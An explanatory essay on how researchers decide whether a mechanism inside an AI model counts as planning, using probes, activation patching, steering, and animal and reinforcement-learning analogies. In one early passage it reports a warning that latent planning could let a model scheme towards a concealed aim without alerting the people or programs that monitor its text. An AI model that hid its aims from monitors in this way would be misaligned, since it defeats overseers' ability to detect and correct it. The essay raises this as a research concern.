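# When an internal mechanism in an AI model counts as planning or as representing a goal

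## The question and the tools used to answer it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A network develops its procedures through training on large amounts of data, rather than having developers write them, so researchers have to examine its internals to work out what those procedures are. Several groups have reported finding mechanisms that they call planning in language models and in networks that play games.

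A rhyming couplet has become the standard example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's small language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the first. A model could improvise, choosing each word to suit the words so far and picking a rhyme only when the last word is due. Or it could choose "rabbit" before starting the second line, then compose a line that leads there. The researchers expected improvisation, as they explain in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), but concluded that the model plans.

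The finished couplet does not show which of these happened. A model that improvised as far as "His hunger was like a starving" could still produce "rabbit" without having prepared for it, because the line calls for an animal, preferably one that goes with carrots and rhymes with "grab it". Many good couplets would not settle the matter either. A model that improvises should sometimes reach a point where no rhyming word fits, but one trained on a lot of verse may have learned phrasings that usually leave a rhyme available. To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine what the network computes before the last word, and alter it.

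The first question is which internal mechanisms count as planning rather than something simpler, such as habit or association. The second is whether a model that contains such a mechanism itself plans, has a goal, or intends to write "rabbit". It may not, because a part can do things that it would be odd to credit to the whole. The human visual system works out distances from small differences between two retinal images, but the person does no geometry. Similarly, researchers who write that a model "chooses" a word may mean only that its computation has made that word the likely one. The dispute is about mechanism rather than ability, since today's language models clearly carry out long tasks, including writing working programs.

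### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models differ in how they divide text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A language model turns each token of the carrot line into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of attention, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position separately. The numbers that the model computes at one layer and one position are called an activation.

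After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. A line of seven words therefore takes at least seven runs, and each run uses only the trained weights and the text so far.

A plan can carry over from one run to the next even though only text passes between them. Attention in these models lets a position use information from earlier positions but never from later ones, so the activations at the line break after "grab it" depend only on the text up to that point. They come out the same in every later run, however much of the second line has been added. If the network computes something about "rabbit" at the line break, every word of the second line can draw on it. Researchers call a position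 where the representation of a later word forms and takes effect a planning site, and in couplets the line break is the obvious candidate.

### Plans in the text and plans in the activations

A model can also plan in the text it writes. Many models write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Asked for a couplet, such a model might list rhymes for "grab it", pick "rabbit" from the list and then write the line. Anyone can read that plan, and its words become part of the input to every later run. Latent planning happens in the activations and leaves no written record. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call the written kind "explicit" and the latent kind "implicit" in *What's the plan?*.

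Latent planning and visible reasoning can occur together. If a model settles on an answer and then writes reasoning that leads to it, a latent plan has produced the visible chain of thought. Maar and colleagues interpret earlier studies of unreliable chains of thought this way. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that latent planning could allow a model to scheme (work towards a concealed aim) without alerting the people or programs that monitor its text.

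Some researchers doubt that language models do much planning of this kind. Maar and colleagues cite an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system which spends constant time on each token cannot be reasoning in any principled way. They reply that such a system could still plan by simpler rules of thumb, and that people plan ahead when they speak even though their general planning abilities are also limited. The reply seems right, at least for the couplet. Constant time per token limits how much a network can work out before it writes the next word, but finding a rhyme for "grab it" does not require much computation.

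### Networks that choose moves

The other main test cases are networks that play games, chiefly chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Search has a familiar meaning in chess, illustrated by Deep Blue, which beat the reigning world champion in 1997. Its programmers wrote a routine that generates possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those, then scores the resulting positions and uses the scores to choose the current move. Anyone who reads the code can find the lines that do this. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) distinguishes such programs from systems that combine a neural network with search, such as AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart Leela Chess Zero, and from networks that play without a search routine.

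A policy network takes in a chess position and, in one pass through its layers, produces a probability for each legal move. Leela's policy network normally works with a separate routine, Monte Carlo tree search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the network's probabilities guide which moves the search explores, and the engine plays the move the search has visited most. Researchers who want to know what the network itself has learned leave the search out, as Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did with Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a 15-layer transformer, the same general kind of network as a language model. It treats each of the 64 squares as an input position, so each activation belongs to a layer and a square, and attention runs in both directions between squares.

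Nobody programmed this network to consider a move and then the reply, so if it looks ahead, it learned to do so in training. It might instead rely on stored rules of thumb, such as favouring knight moves that attack two pieces at once, which it could recognise from the geometry of the board without considering what happens next. Strong play does not show which method the network uses, just as a good rhyme does not show that it was planned. Leela's training makes the question harder to answer, because the developers train the policy network to match how often the tree search visited each move in games that the system played against itself. The network therefore learns to reproduce the results of a search, which it could do by looking ahead or by storing what looking ahead tends to recommend in positions of a given type.

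### Tools for reading activations

Some interpretability tools only read a model's activations, while others change them and record what happens to the output. The tools that only read mostly depend on features, which are directions or units in the activations that researchers have tied to a recognisable concept. A "rabbit" feature, for example, would become active on text about rabbits. People label a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active and naming what those passages have in common. Many researchers avoid using single neurons as features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The notion of a feature is useful, but the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of it, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

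Researchers often find features with a transcoder, an added network that they train to imitate one of the model's MLPs while keeping most of its own units switched off. The arithmetic is short. From the MLP's input h, the transcoder computes a list of feature activations

z = f(Wh + b)

and then rebuilds the MLP's output as Vz + c. Training sets the numbers in W, b, V and c, and the function f helps to hold most entries of z at zero. At the line break of the carrot couplet, thousands of unlabelled numbers might in this way reduce to a short list of active features: the end of a line of verse, a sound that rhymes with "grab it", perhaps "rabbit". A cross-layer transcoder covers the whole stack of layers. Each of its features reads from one layer and contributes to the rebuilt outputs of that layer and all the later ones. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million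 features.

An attribution graph shows how such features affect one another in producing a particular output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder's features and trace the computation through the resulting model. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs, and error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. An arrow from one feature to another has the weight a × w, where a is how active the first feature is and w is how strongly it feeds the second. Because the full graph is too large to read, they prune it to the nodes and arrows that contribute most.

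The graph for the last word of the couplet should differ depending on whether the model improvises or plans. If it improvises, the influences on "rabbit" should arrive by separate routes, one for sense and one for rhyme, which meet only at the end of the line. If it plans, a node for "rabbit" should already be present at the line break, with a path of arrows from there to the last word. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph can show what information moved from "grab it" to the line break but not why attention moved it. The graph also describes the substitute network, which may arrive at the same word by a different route than the original model does. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses to test on the original model.

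Probes require fewer resources. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information out of activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) collect the activations at the line break from many couplets and train a probe to predict the word that will end the second line. If the probe does well on couplets that were not in its training data, those activations contain information about the ending. A probe alone cannot establish whether the model uses that information.

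### Tools for changing activations

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. It needs two prompts, and the carrot line can be paired with one of Ma and Rui's opening lines, "She felt a sudden sense of fright." A researcher runs the model on the fright line and saves the activation at the line break, then runs the model on the carrot line, replaces the activation at its line break with the saved one, and lets the model continue. If the second line now ends in "night" or another rhyme for "fright", the activation at the line break contained information about the rhyme. If the line still ends in "rabbit", the rhyme came from somewhere else, perhaps directly from "grab it". Repeating the procedure at each layer and position shows where the rhyme comes from at each stage.

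Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching finds only the parts of a network that deal with the difference between the two prompts. The carrot line and the fright line differ in subject as well as in sound, so a pair that differed only in the closing sound would isolate the rhyme better. The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from a run that shows some behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The two tests can give different answers. If two components each supply the rhyme, and either would be enough alone, disrupting one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only the second test would wrongly conclude that the component plays no part.

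Ablation removes an activation instead of exchanging it. The researcher sets it to zero, or to its average over many texts, and observes how the output changes. Switching off a "rabbit" feature at the line break should make "rabbit" a less likely ending if the model had planned it there, and should make little difference if the model improvises. Ablating the entire activation is a less specific test, because the activation may also encode that the text is English, that it is verse and that it concerns a carrot. If the second line then came out badly, the researcher couldn't tell whether the cause was losing the plan or losing this other information.

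Steering adds or suppresses a feature or direction during a run. Maar and colleagues make their steering vectors by averaging. They take the activations at a given position over many opening lines with one rhyme, do the same for lines with another rhyme, and compute

s = m × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme),

where m is a constant that they set to 1.5. They then add s to the activation at a single token, such as the line break, and leave every other position alone. If that activation governs the ending, the second line should now finish on the new rhyme. Researchers who have a transcoder can steer with its features instead, for instance by suppressing "rabbit" at the line break and adding "green".

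In all these experiments, the words in the middle of the line are as important to examine as the last word. A model could represent "rabbit" from the line break onwards without that representation affecting its choice of the words "His hunger was like a starving".

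## Planning, habit and stored prediction

A system plans when it represents an outcome, has some grasp of what leads to what, and chooses its steps because of both. The last condition matters because a system can meet the first two and still act out of habit. For example, a woman is driving to a friend's house, and the first two miles are the same as her route to work. Where the routes split, she turns towards the office out of habit. She has a plan for the journey and knows which road leads to her friend's house, but she doesn't make that turn because of either.

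The definition does not require consciousness, words or a comparison of several options, though the everyday word sometimes suggests them. The plan also doesn't have to work, so a driver with an out-of-date map is still planning. In the carrot couplet, the outcome would be a line that ends in "rabbit", the grasp of what leads to what would cover which phrases can sensibly lead to that word, and the steps would be the words "His hunger was like a starving". If "rabbit" had no influence on those words, the model would resemble the driver at the junction.

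### Acting well without a plan

A reflex can serve a purpose without representing it. Blinking when something flies towards the eye protects it, but the nerves responsible only need information about the approaching object. A cached policy is closer to planning because it is learned from experience. It is a stored link from a situation to an action, or to a value for that action, which a system uses without considering what the action will lead to. For example, a driver who turns towards the office out of habit learned that link over years of arriving at work, but the link holds no information about the office.

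In the 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some fixed length, such as an hour. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as those of the people who compiled the list, but Block argued that it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence it displays belongs to those people. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

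Block's table, which has an entry for every possible history, would pass any behavioural test of planning, including those described below. It would still not plan, because each entry is independent of the others. A person who learns that a bridge has closed will change every route that used it, but somebody would have to rewrite each of those routes in the table separately.

Nobody could build a table of every possible passage of text. A vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10^80 different strings of twenty words, about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. A language model that completes couplets nobody has written before is therefore not looking them up in a complete table. The realistic alternative to planning is a much smaller set of habits that happen to generalise well, which is harder to rule out.

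### Plans and habits in animals

Psychologists faced this problem with rats. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes the leading theories of the early twentieth century, which held that learning strengthens connections between stimuli and responses. On this view, a rat runs a maze faster each day because each junction has become more strongly connected to a particular turn. Edward Tolman argued instead that the rat learns a map of the maze. Both accounts explain the faster running, so researchers looked for cases where the two predict different results. In one such case, rats that had wandered through a maze without reward later learned to reach food there faster than rats new to it. They had learned something about the layout while there was no reward to strengthen any response.

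Tolman's supporters also noticed that rats sometimes hesitate at a junction and look back and forth. Rats that do this more learn better, and they do it less with practice, which suggests that they shift from searching a mental map to something more automatic. Later work found that place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that respond to particular locations, become active at choice points in a pattern consistent with the rat mentally exploring the routes ahead. Damage to the hippocampus stops rats from looking back and forth.

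A rat's skill at finding its way might depend on mechanisms specific to space, so later researchers studied the same question with lever pressing. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with illness. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the general design, which uses two groups of rats. Both groups receive the pellets and an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them sick, but only one group receives the two together. The experimenter then gives each rat the lever again but delivers no pellets. If pressing still produced pellets, a rat could learn directly that pressing now has a bad result, and even a habit would weaken. Without pellets, a rat can press less only by combining what it learned about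 the lever with what it later learned about the pellets.

Moderately trained rats press less after this treatment, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. A version with two levers, each producing a different flavour, tests whether illness merely makes the rats sluggish. Sluggish rats would press both levers less, but rats that represent the outcomes should avoid only the lever that produced the spoiled flavour. Rats can also press more when an outcome gains value. Thirsty rats pressed a lever to earn either a salt solution or plain water. When they were later short of salt, the rats that had earned the salt solution pressed more than those that had earned water.

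Contingency degradation changes whether an action makes any difference to getting an outcome, without changing the outcome's value. It tests whether an animal grasps what leads to the outcome, whereas devaluation tests whether it represents the outcome itself. In a typical experiment of the kind that *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* credits to Balleine and Dickinson, a rat learns to press a lever for a pellet, and then the pellets start to arrive whether it presses or not. A rat that tracks what its pressing causes will press less, although it likes the pellets as much as before. *Controlling one's world* describes a version with marmosets, which could earn two different juices with two different actions. It treated the animals as goal-directed if they worked less for a juice when the same juice was also arriving without the action.

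With long practice, the same lever press can stop depending on the value of the pellet, so the rat keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse to eat. Dickinson argued in 1985 that this happens because a well-practised rat presses and receives pellets at steady rates, and so no longer experiences any connection between pressing more and getting more. On his account, the amount of training is not itself the cause. Bouton's group found that predictability matters too. When a tone signalled that pressing would be rewarded, but the reward came in only about half of the tones, rats remained sensitive to devaluation after about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas the usual procedure can create a habit in about 360. When every tone brought a reward, a habit formed.

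An animal that forms a habit keeps what it knew before. Bouton reports that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a habitual action goal-directed again. Damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, leaves rats sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while damage to a neighbouring part makes them insensitive to it early in training. The two kinds of control therefore coexist in one animal, and either can produce the same movement. A network could likewise contain a planning mechanism that some of its outputs do not depend on.

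The devaluation test is easier to interpret when the animal changes its behaviour than when it does not. An animal that presses less must have used something it learned about the pellet. If it presses as much as before, it may be acting from habit, or the devaluation may have failed. A failure to respond to a change is therefore weak evidence of habit until the experimenter has checked that the change registered. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, showed that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake people's goal-directed actions for habits. Experimenters have also struggled to reproduce in humans the shift from action to habit that they see in rats. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that the other standard test did not detect this shift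 either.

### Three ways to value an action

Reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how a system can learn to collect reward, defines this distinction precisely. It describes a task by its states (such as positions in a maze), the actions available in each state, the transitions between states that those actions cause, and the rewards. Model-free control learns a value for each action directly from the rewards that follow it. Model-based control learns the transitions and rewards, then uses them to calculate each action's value when the system has to choose. "Model" here means the system's internal model of its task, so a neural network can be model-free.

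A model-free system stores a cached value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. In the simplest version, each time it takes the action and later receives a total reward r, it updates the value by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r − Q(s, a)],

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the system received and what it expected. If α is 0.5 and an action always earns 10, the cached value goes from 0 to 5, then to 7.5, then to 8.75, and settles at 10. The stored number does not record what the reward was or where it came from.

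A model-based system calculates the value from the transitions:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)].

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, R(s′) is the reward there, and the sum runs over all the states the action might lead to. The last term is the value of the best action a′ available from s′, which the system calculates in the same way, step by step to the end of the task. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. This is planning in the sense defined above because the choice depends on both the outcomes, given by the rewards, and what leads to what, given by the transition probabilities.

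The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced, lies between these two. It stores a prediction of which states will follow an action and combines the prediction with current rewards at the moment of choice. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the formula for the value of a state, and the version for an action is

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × R(s′),

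M(s, a, s′) = E[I(s₁ = s′) + γ × I(s₂ = s′) + γ² × I(s₃ = s′) + …].

Here s₁ is the state after one step, s₂ the state after two, and I equals 1 when the statement in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise. M is therefore the expected number of later visits to s′, with distant visits discounted. The system learns M from its own experience, much as a model-free system learns Q. M records where each action tends to lead, but not the individual steps in between.

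### One maze and two changes

In a small maze, going left from the start leads to A and then to X, where the reward is 10. Going right leads to B and then to Y, where the reward is 4. Suppose γ is 1, so that delay does not matter, and all three systems explore the maze until their values settle. The cached values are 10 for left and 4 for right. The successor representation predicts one visit to A and one to X after going left, which gives 0 + 10 = 10, and one visit to B and one to Y after going right, which gives 0 + 4 = 4. The planner traces the steps and gets the same numbers. All three systems go left, so observing that choice cannot distinguish them.

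In a maze version of outcome devaluation, the experimenter now removes the reward at X, places each system there so that it finds no reward, and returns it to the start. The planner traces left to A and A to X, finds 0 there, and goes right. The successor representation still predicts a visit to X after going left, but it multiplies that visit by the new reward of 0 and also goes right. The cached value for left is still 10, because the system that uses it has not gone left from the start since the change. With a learning rate of 0.5, that system needs two unrewarded trips, which lower the value to 5 and then to 2.5, before right has the higher value.

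The second change restores the rewards and swaps where A and B lead, so that A leads to Y and B to X. The experimenter places each system at A a few times and at B a few times so that it can learn the new connections, but never places it at the start. The planner combines the old step from the start to A with the new step from A to Y, does the same for B, gets 4 for left and 10 for right, and goes right. The cached values at the start are still 10 for left and 4 for right, so the system that uses them goes left. The successor representation has updated its predictions for A and B, but it updates its predictions for the start only on journeys that begin there. It still predicts that left ends at X, so the system that uses it also goes left.

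| System | Original maze | X reduced to 0 | Rewards restored, A and B swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached policy | 10 against 4: left | 10 against 4: left | 10 against 4: left |
| Successor representation | 10 against 4: left | 0 against 4: right | 10 against 4: left |
| Planner | 10 against 4: left | 0 against 4: right | 4 against 10: right |

Passing a devaluation test is not enough to show that a system plans. A system can pass with a stored prediction of where its actions end up, provided that it looks up the current value of those places. Its choices depend on represented outcomes, but it does not use the individual steps when it chooses. It therefore meets only part of the definition, and it fails when the steps change but the values of the places stay the same. Researchers can apply the same logic inside a network by changing a represented outcome or a represented connection.

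A system can also plan before the moment of choice. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) mentions an algorithm called Dyna, which uses a model of the world to generate simulated experience and trains a model-free system on it. After finding X empty, such a system could rehearse the trip from the start to X until its cached value for left had dropped, and then go right at the first opportunity. It would choose from cached values, but the rehearsal that updated them would have used both the map and the new outcome. Whether the system counts as planning depends on whether we include the rehearsal or look only at the choice.

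### Stored predictions in people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people use a successor representation, the middle row of the table. People who relied entirely on cached values would not adapt to a change in rewards or in the sequence of events until they had new experience of the whole route, while people who planned fully would adapt to both. People who used a successor representation would adapt to new rewards but neglect changes in the sequence. In two behavioural studies, the researchers found that people were more sensitive to changes in rewards than to changes in the sequence. They describe this as evidence for a more cognitive kind of habit, in which a person stores predictions about the future rather than bare responses.

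A planner that is slow to revise its map could produce a similar difference. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) simulates such a planner, a model-based system with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. In the maze, one empty visit to X would reduce the planner's estimate of the reward there from 10 to 1, so it would go right. One experience of each swapped passage would leave it 70% confident in the old connections. Left would then be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 and right 5.8, so it would still go left. After a second experience of each passage, the values would be 6.94 and 7.06, and it would switch. A system using the successor representation would not switch however often it passed through A and B, unless it also set out from the starting point. Varying the amount of experience can therefore distinguish the two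 explanations, but one round of testing might not.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives only one result per animal because experimenters can't keep devaluing the same food from one trial to the next. In 2005, Daw and others proposed that the brain runs model-based and model-free systems side by side and relies more on whichever is less uncertain. In a 2011 experiment, Daw and colleagues sought to measure both systems' influence in the same people, using a task that would test for it on every trial.

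Seventeen adults played 201 rounds each. In each round, a person chose between two symbols (Tibetan characters that meant nothing to them), and the choice led to one of two coloured screens. This report calls the screens pink and blue, and names each symbol after the screen it usually led to. The pink symbol led to the pink screen 70% of the time and to the blue screen otherwise, and the blue symbol did the reverse. There the person chose between two more options and either won money or did not. The chances of winning drifted between 25% and 75% throughout, so everyone had to keep learning. The players knew that the links between symbols and screens would stay fixed, but had to find out which symbol went with which screen.

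The informative rounds are those in which a symbol leads to its less likely screen. Suppose a person chooses the pink symbol, lands on the blue screen and wins, with every value starting at 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5. A cached policy raises the value of the pink symbol to 0.75 and leaves the blue symbol at 0.5, so the person should choose pink again. A planner instead raises the value of the blue screen to 0.75. The pink symbol leads to that screen with probability 0.3 and the blue symbol with probability 0.7, so the pink symbol is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and the blue symbol 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. A person who plans should therefore switch to the blue symbol.

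The players' choices showed signs of both caching and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their choice of symbol, as expected from caching, but the effect also depended on whether the screen had been the usual one, as expected from planning. Both effects were statistically strong across the group. The first was clear in 14 of the 17 individual players and the second in 10, including 7 who showed both. Daw and colleagues then fitted a mixture of the two systems to each person's choices. The median weight was 39% on the model-based values and 61% on the model-free ones. With those weights, the values in the example above are 0.68 for the pink symbol and 0.57 for the blue, so a typical player would lean towards repeating the choice, though less than one who relied only on cached values.

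Brain scans gave reason to doubt that the two systems are separate. Researchers had taken activity in the ventral striatum as a sign of model-free prediction errors. Daw and colleagues found that it also reflected model-based values, more strongly in people whose choices reflected those values too. They suggested that a model-based system might train a model-free one, which would then store the results of planning and act on them without further planning. Leela's policy network is trained in much the same way, on the results of a tree search.

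### Habits that imitate planning

The two-step task assumes that a system without a model will reinforce its choice of symbol when it wins. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, built simulated players that break this assumption. They first showed that planning gives almost no advantage in the original game. The best planner won 55.7% of rounds and the best simple cached policy won 55.8%, against 50% for random choice. Researchers adapting the task for animals would therefore want planning to make more of a difference, so Akam and colleagues simulated a version in which it does. This version had one option per screen, an 80% chance of reaching the usual screen, and win rates of 80% on one screen and 20% on the other, which swapped from time to time. The planner won 64.9% of rounds in this version, and the simple cached policy won 59.4%.

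As a side effect of the change, even the simple cached policy seemed to take the unusual screens into account, although it ignored them by design. A player who has chosen the better symbol for a while has built up a large gap between the two cached values, and so tends to repeat the choice. That player also gets more wins on the usual screen and more losses on the unusual one, so repeating a choice is correlated with the same events that a planner would respond to. An analysis that accounted for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed the false signal.

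Two of the simulated players imitated planning in a way that this correction could not detect. One based its choice on the last result: after a win, it chose the symbol for the screen it had won on, pink or blue, and after a loss, it chose the symbol for the other screen. It learned these responses by model-free means and applied them as fixed habits. In the example above, it would switch to the blue symbol after winning on blue, as the planner does. Akam and colleagues could distinguish it from a planner only by looking at earlier rounds, because its choices depended on the last round alone, while a planner's depend on several past rounds, with recent rounds counting more.

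The other, more capable imitator estimated which screen was currently the good one, updated that estimate after every round using the rules of probability, and chose the matching symbol. Past rounds influenced its choices less and less over time, as they do a planner's, and it won about as often as the planner. Only a detailed comparison of how well each model fitted the sequence of choices could distinguish the two.

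On the definition above, this player does not plan, because nothing in it represents that the pink symbol leads to the pink screen. The step from "pink is good" to "choose the pink symbol" is a stored response. The player still does more than people usually mean by habit, since it represents a hidden fact about its world and responds sensibly to evidence. But an internal representation of something important can control behaviour through a fixed rule as easily as through a plan.

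Swapping where the symbols lead would expose the rule, for the same reason that the second change in the maze exposed the successor representation. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a two-step task with such reversals. When the pink symbol starts to lead mostly to blue, the old response to a win on pink becomes the wrong one. A player could still imitate planning by storing a second set of responses for the reversed version and learning when to use it. An imitator would need more responses with each added change, and would eventually need Block's table. According to the same paper, in people with extensive training, choices that look model-based can persist despite a distracting second task that normally disrupts planning. People may therefore drift into imitating planning with practice.

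### Kind or degree

Dolan and Dayan describe model-based and model-free control as two ends of a spectrum. The successor representation supports this view better than the mixed behaviour of Daw's players does, because it is a single method with some of a planner's abilities but not others. The players' behaviour also seems to fit a spectrum, but it could come from combining two distinct kinds of control, without any intermediate kind.

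Plans vary in degree in at least four ways. The horizon is how far ahead the represented outcome lies, which is about seven words for a couplet and could be several paragraphs for an essay. Specificity is how exactly the system represents that outcome. "Rabbit" is more specific than "something about animals". The number of options is how many courses of action the system considers, which may be only one. Dependence between steps is how much the right choice at one step depends on what happens at another. Packing a suitcase takes many steps that can mostly go in any order, while one wrong push in Sokoban can make a later push impossible.

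A system can plan without comparing alternatives. Deep Blue did compare them, evaluating enormous numbers of move sequences in which each move depended on the one before. A language model writing a poem could settle on "rabbit" at a line break as the end of the next line, then write towards it. It would have a specific outcome and a short horizon, but it might have considered no other word. This would still be planning if "rabbit" affected the choice of the words before it through what the model has learned about which phrases lead where. Search is a more demanding form of planning because it needs several options to compare, so evidence that a model planned towards one option is not evidence that it searched.

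The boundary between planning and caching is not sharp, because a system can plan only part of the way. Suppose a system represents the first step in the maze, from the start to A or B, but relies on cached values for A and B themselves. After finding X empty, it would still go left, since its stored value for A has not changed. After the swap, it would go right, because starting from A and ending at Y would have lowered its value for A to 4, and starting from B would have raised its value for B to 10. The successor representation passes the test with X empty and fails the swap test, while this system does the reverse, so the two cannot be ranked on a single scale from habit to planning. An experimenter can still establish which facts the choice at the start depends on. For this system, they include the connection from the start to A but not the connection from A to X.

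## Information about the future that a model holds but may not use

Anticipation is the weakest property that researchers have called planning. It means that an observer can predict some of a model's later output from its current activations. Anticipation is a sensible place to start looking for latent planning, but it does not show whether the anticipated outcome affects the steps that lead to it. Most early studies measured only anticipation, and some called it planning.

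### How much of the later text researchers can decode

Pal, Sun and colleagues (*Future Lens*, 2023) asked how many upcoming tokens they could recover from a single activation in GPT-J-6B, a language model with six billion trained weights. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The model uses the activation at "in" to predict "New", but that activation might also contain information about "York" and "City".

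Their most successful method copied the activation into a separate run of the model on an unrelated prompt and let that run continue. The prompt consisted of ten lists of numbers instead of words, which they had trained to bring out whatever the activation contained about later tokens. This method recovered the token after the next one in more than 48% of cases, against 20.1% for a baseline based only on which tokens tend to follow which. For names that span several tokens, it was right 44%, 42% and 37% of the time at one, two and three tokens past the next one. It worked best with activations from the middle layers.

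The result is more modest than it sounds because Pal and colleagues supplied the preceding tokens when they scored a later one. For example, the second run already contained "New" when it had to produce "York". They also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which skews the sample towards predictable text.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural-network probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted six properties of the response: how long it would be, how many reasoning steps it would contain, which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after explaining itself, whether its answer would be correct, and whether its verdict on a statement would match the truth. The probes beat chance on all six. They were less accurate when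 trained on one dataset and tested on another, but still beat chance. Within each model family, the probes did better on larger models.

In the same study, models were much worse than the probes at estimating the length of their own responses, so the activations contained information that the models' estimates did not reflect. Probe accuracy for the story animal and for correctness started high, fell in the middle of the response and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as an initial plan, then word-by-word writing, then refinement. But they reused probes trained on the prompt, so the dip could also mean that the model encodes the same information differently once it is writing.

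*Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues) showed that patching the activation at a paragraph break carries over information about the next paragraph. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) then used two decoders to measure how much information the activation carries in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One decoder inserted the activation into an otherwise blank run and had the model generate text. The other used a trained linear map to turn the activation into a summary vector, from which a separate program wrote a paragraph.

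The researchers scored each decoded paragraph by its similarity in meaning to the real one. A run given no information scored 0.20, and a run given all the preceding text scored 0.82. The two decoders scored 0.43 and 0.55, while a run given only the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50. One activation therefore provided about as much information as those five tokens. Most of that information was about the subject. The linear map produced a paragraph in the right general area 76% of the time, but matched the original in moderate detail only 3% of the time. They also tried to decode an outline of the whole response from its start, and recovered little beyond the general subject.

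The information also appeared late. In tests of Gemma-2-9B on texts that moved from one topic to another, similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 just before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. In an earlier post, also titled *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov distinguished explicit steering, in which a model represents where the text should end up, from implicit steering, in which it follows well-learned formulas from one state to the next. Implicit steering is close to a cached policy. Pochinkov called the evidence for explicit planning in the Llama model weak.

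The information seems to extend further ahead on some tasks than on others. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the computation before an output token contains about later tokens. On strings generated from a formal grammar, the information was mainly about the next few tokens and declined steadily with distance. On a path-finding task, the amount of information stayed comparatively high for later positions.

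### From decoding to planning

Pochinkov and colleagues propose a "Decodability Hypothesis", on which planning at a given scale exists if researchers can decode content at that scale before the model generates it. This makes planning easy to test, but it settles by definition what an argument ought to establish. To reach planning in the fuller sense, the argument needs four premises:

1. A probe predicts some of the later output from present activations, better than chance.
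2. It succeeds because the model has already worked out and represented that output.
3. The model uses this representation when it produces the output.
4. The representation also affects what the model writes on the way there.

The studies above establish the first premise. The second does not follow from it, because a probe may compute part of the prediction itself. If the software always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the whole response. Activations that fully encode the prompt then contain, strictly speaking, all the information about the response, and a probe's success shows only that this information is easy to extract. A teacher who reads an exam question can often guess how long a student's answer will be, even if the student hasn't planned it. A probe that predicts response length might likewise be detecting the type of question in the prompt. Researchers reduce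 this risk by using simple probes, which can compute little themselves.

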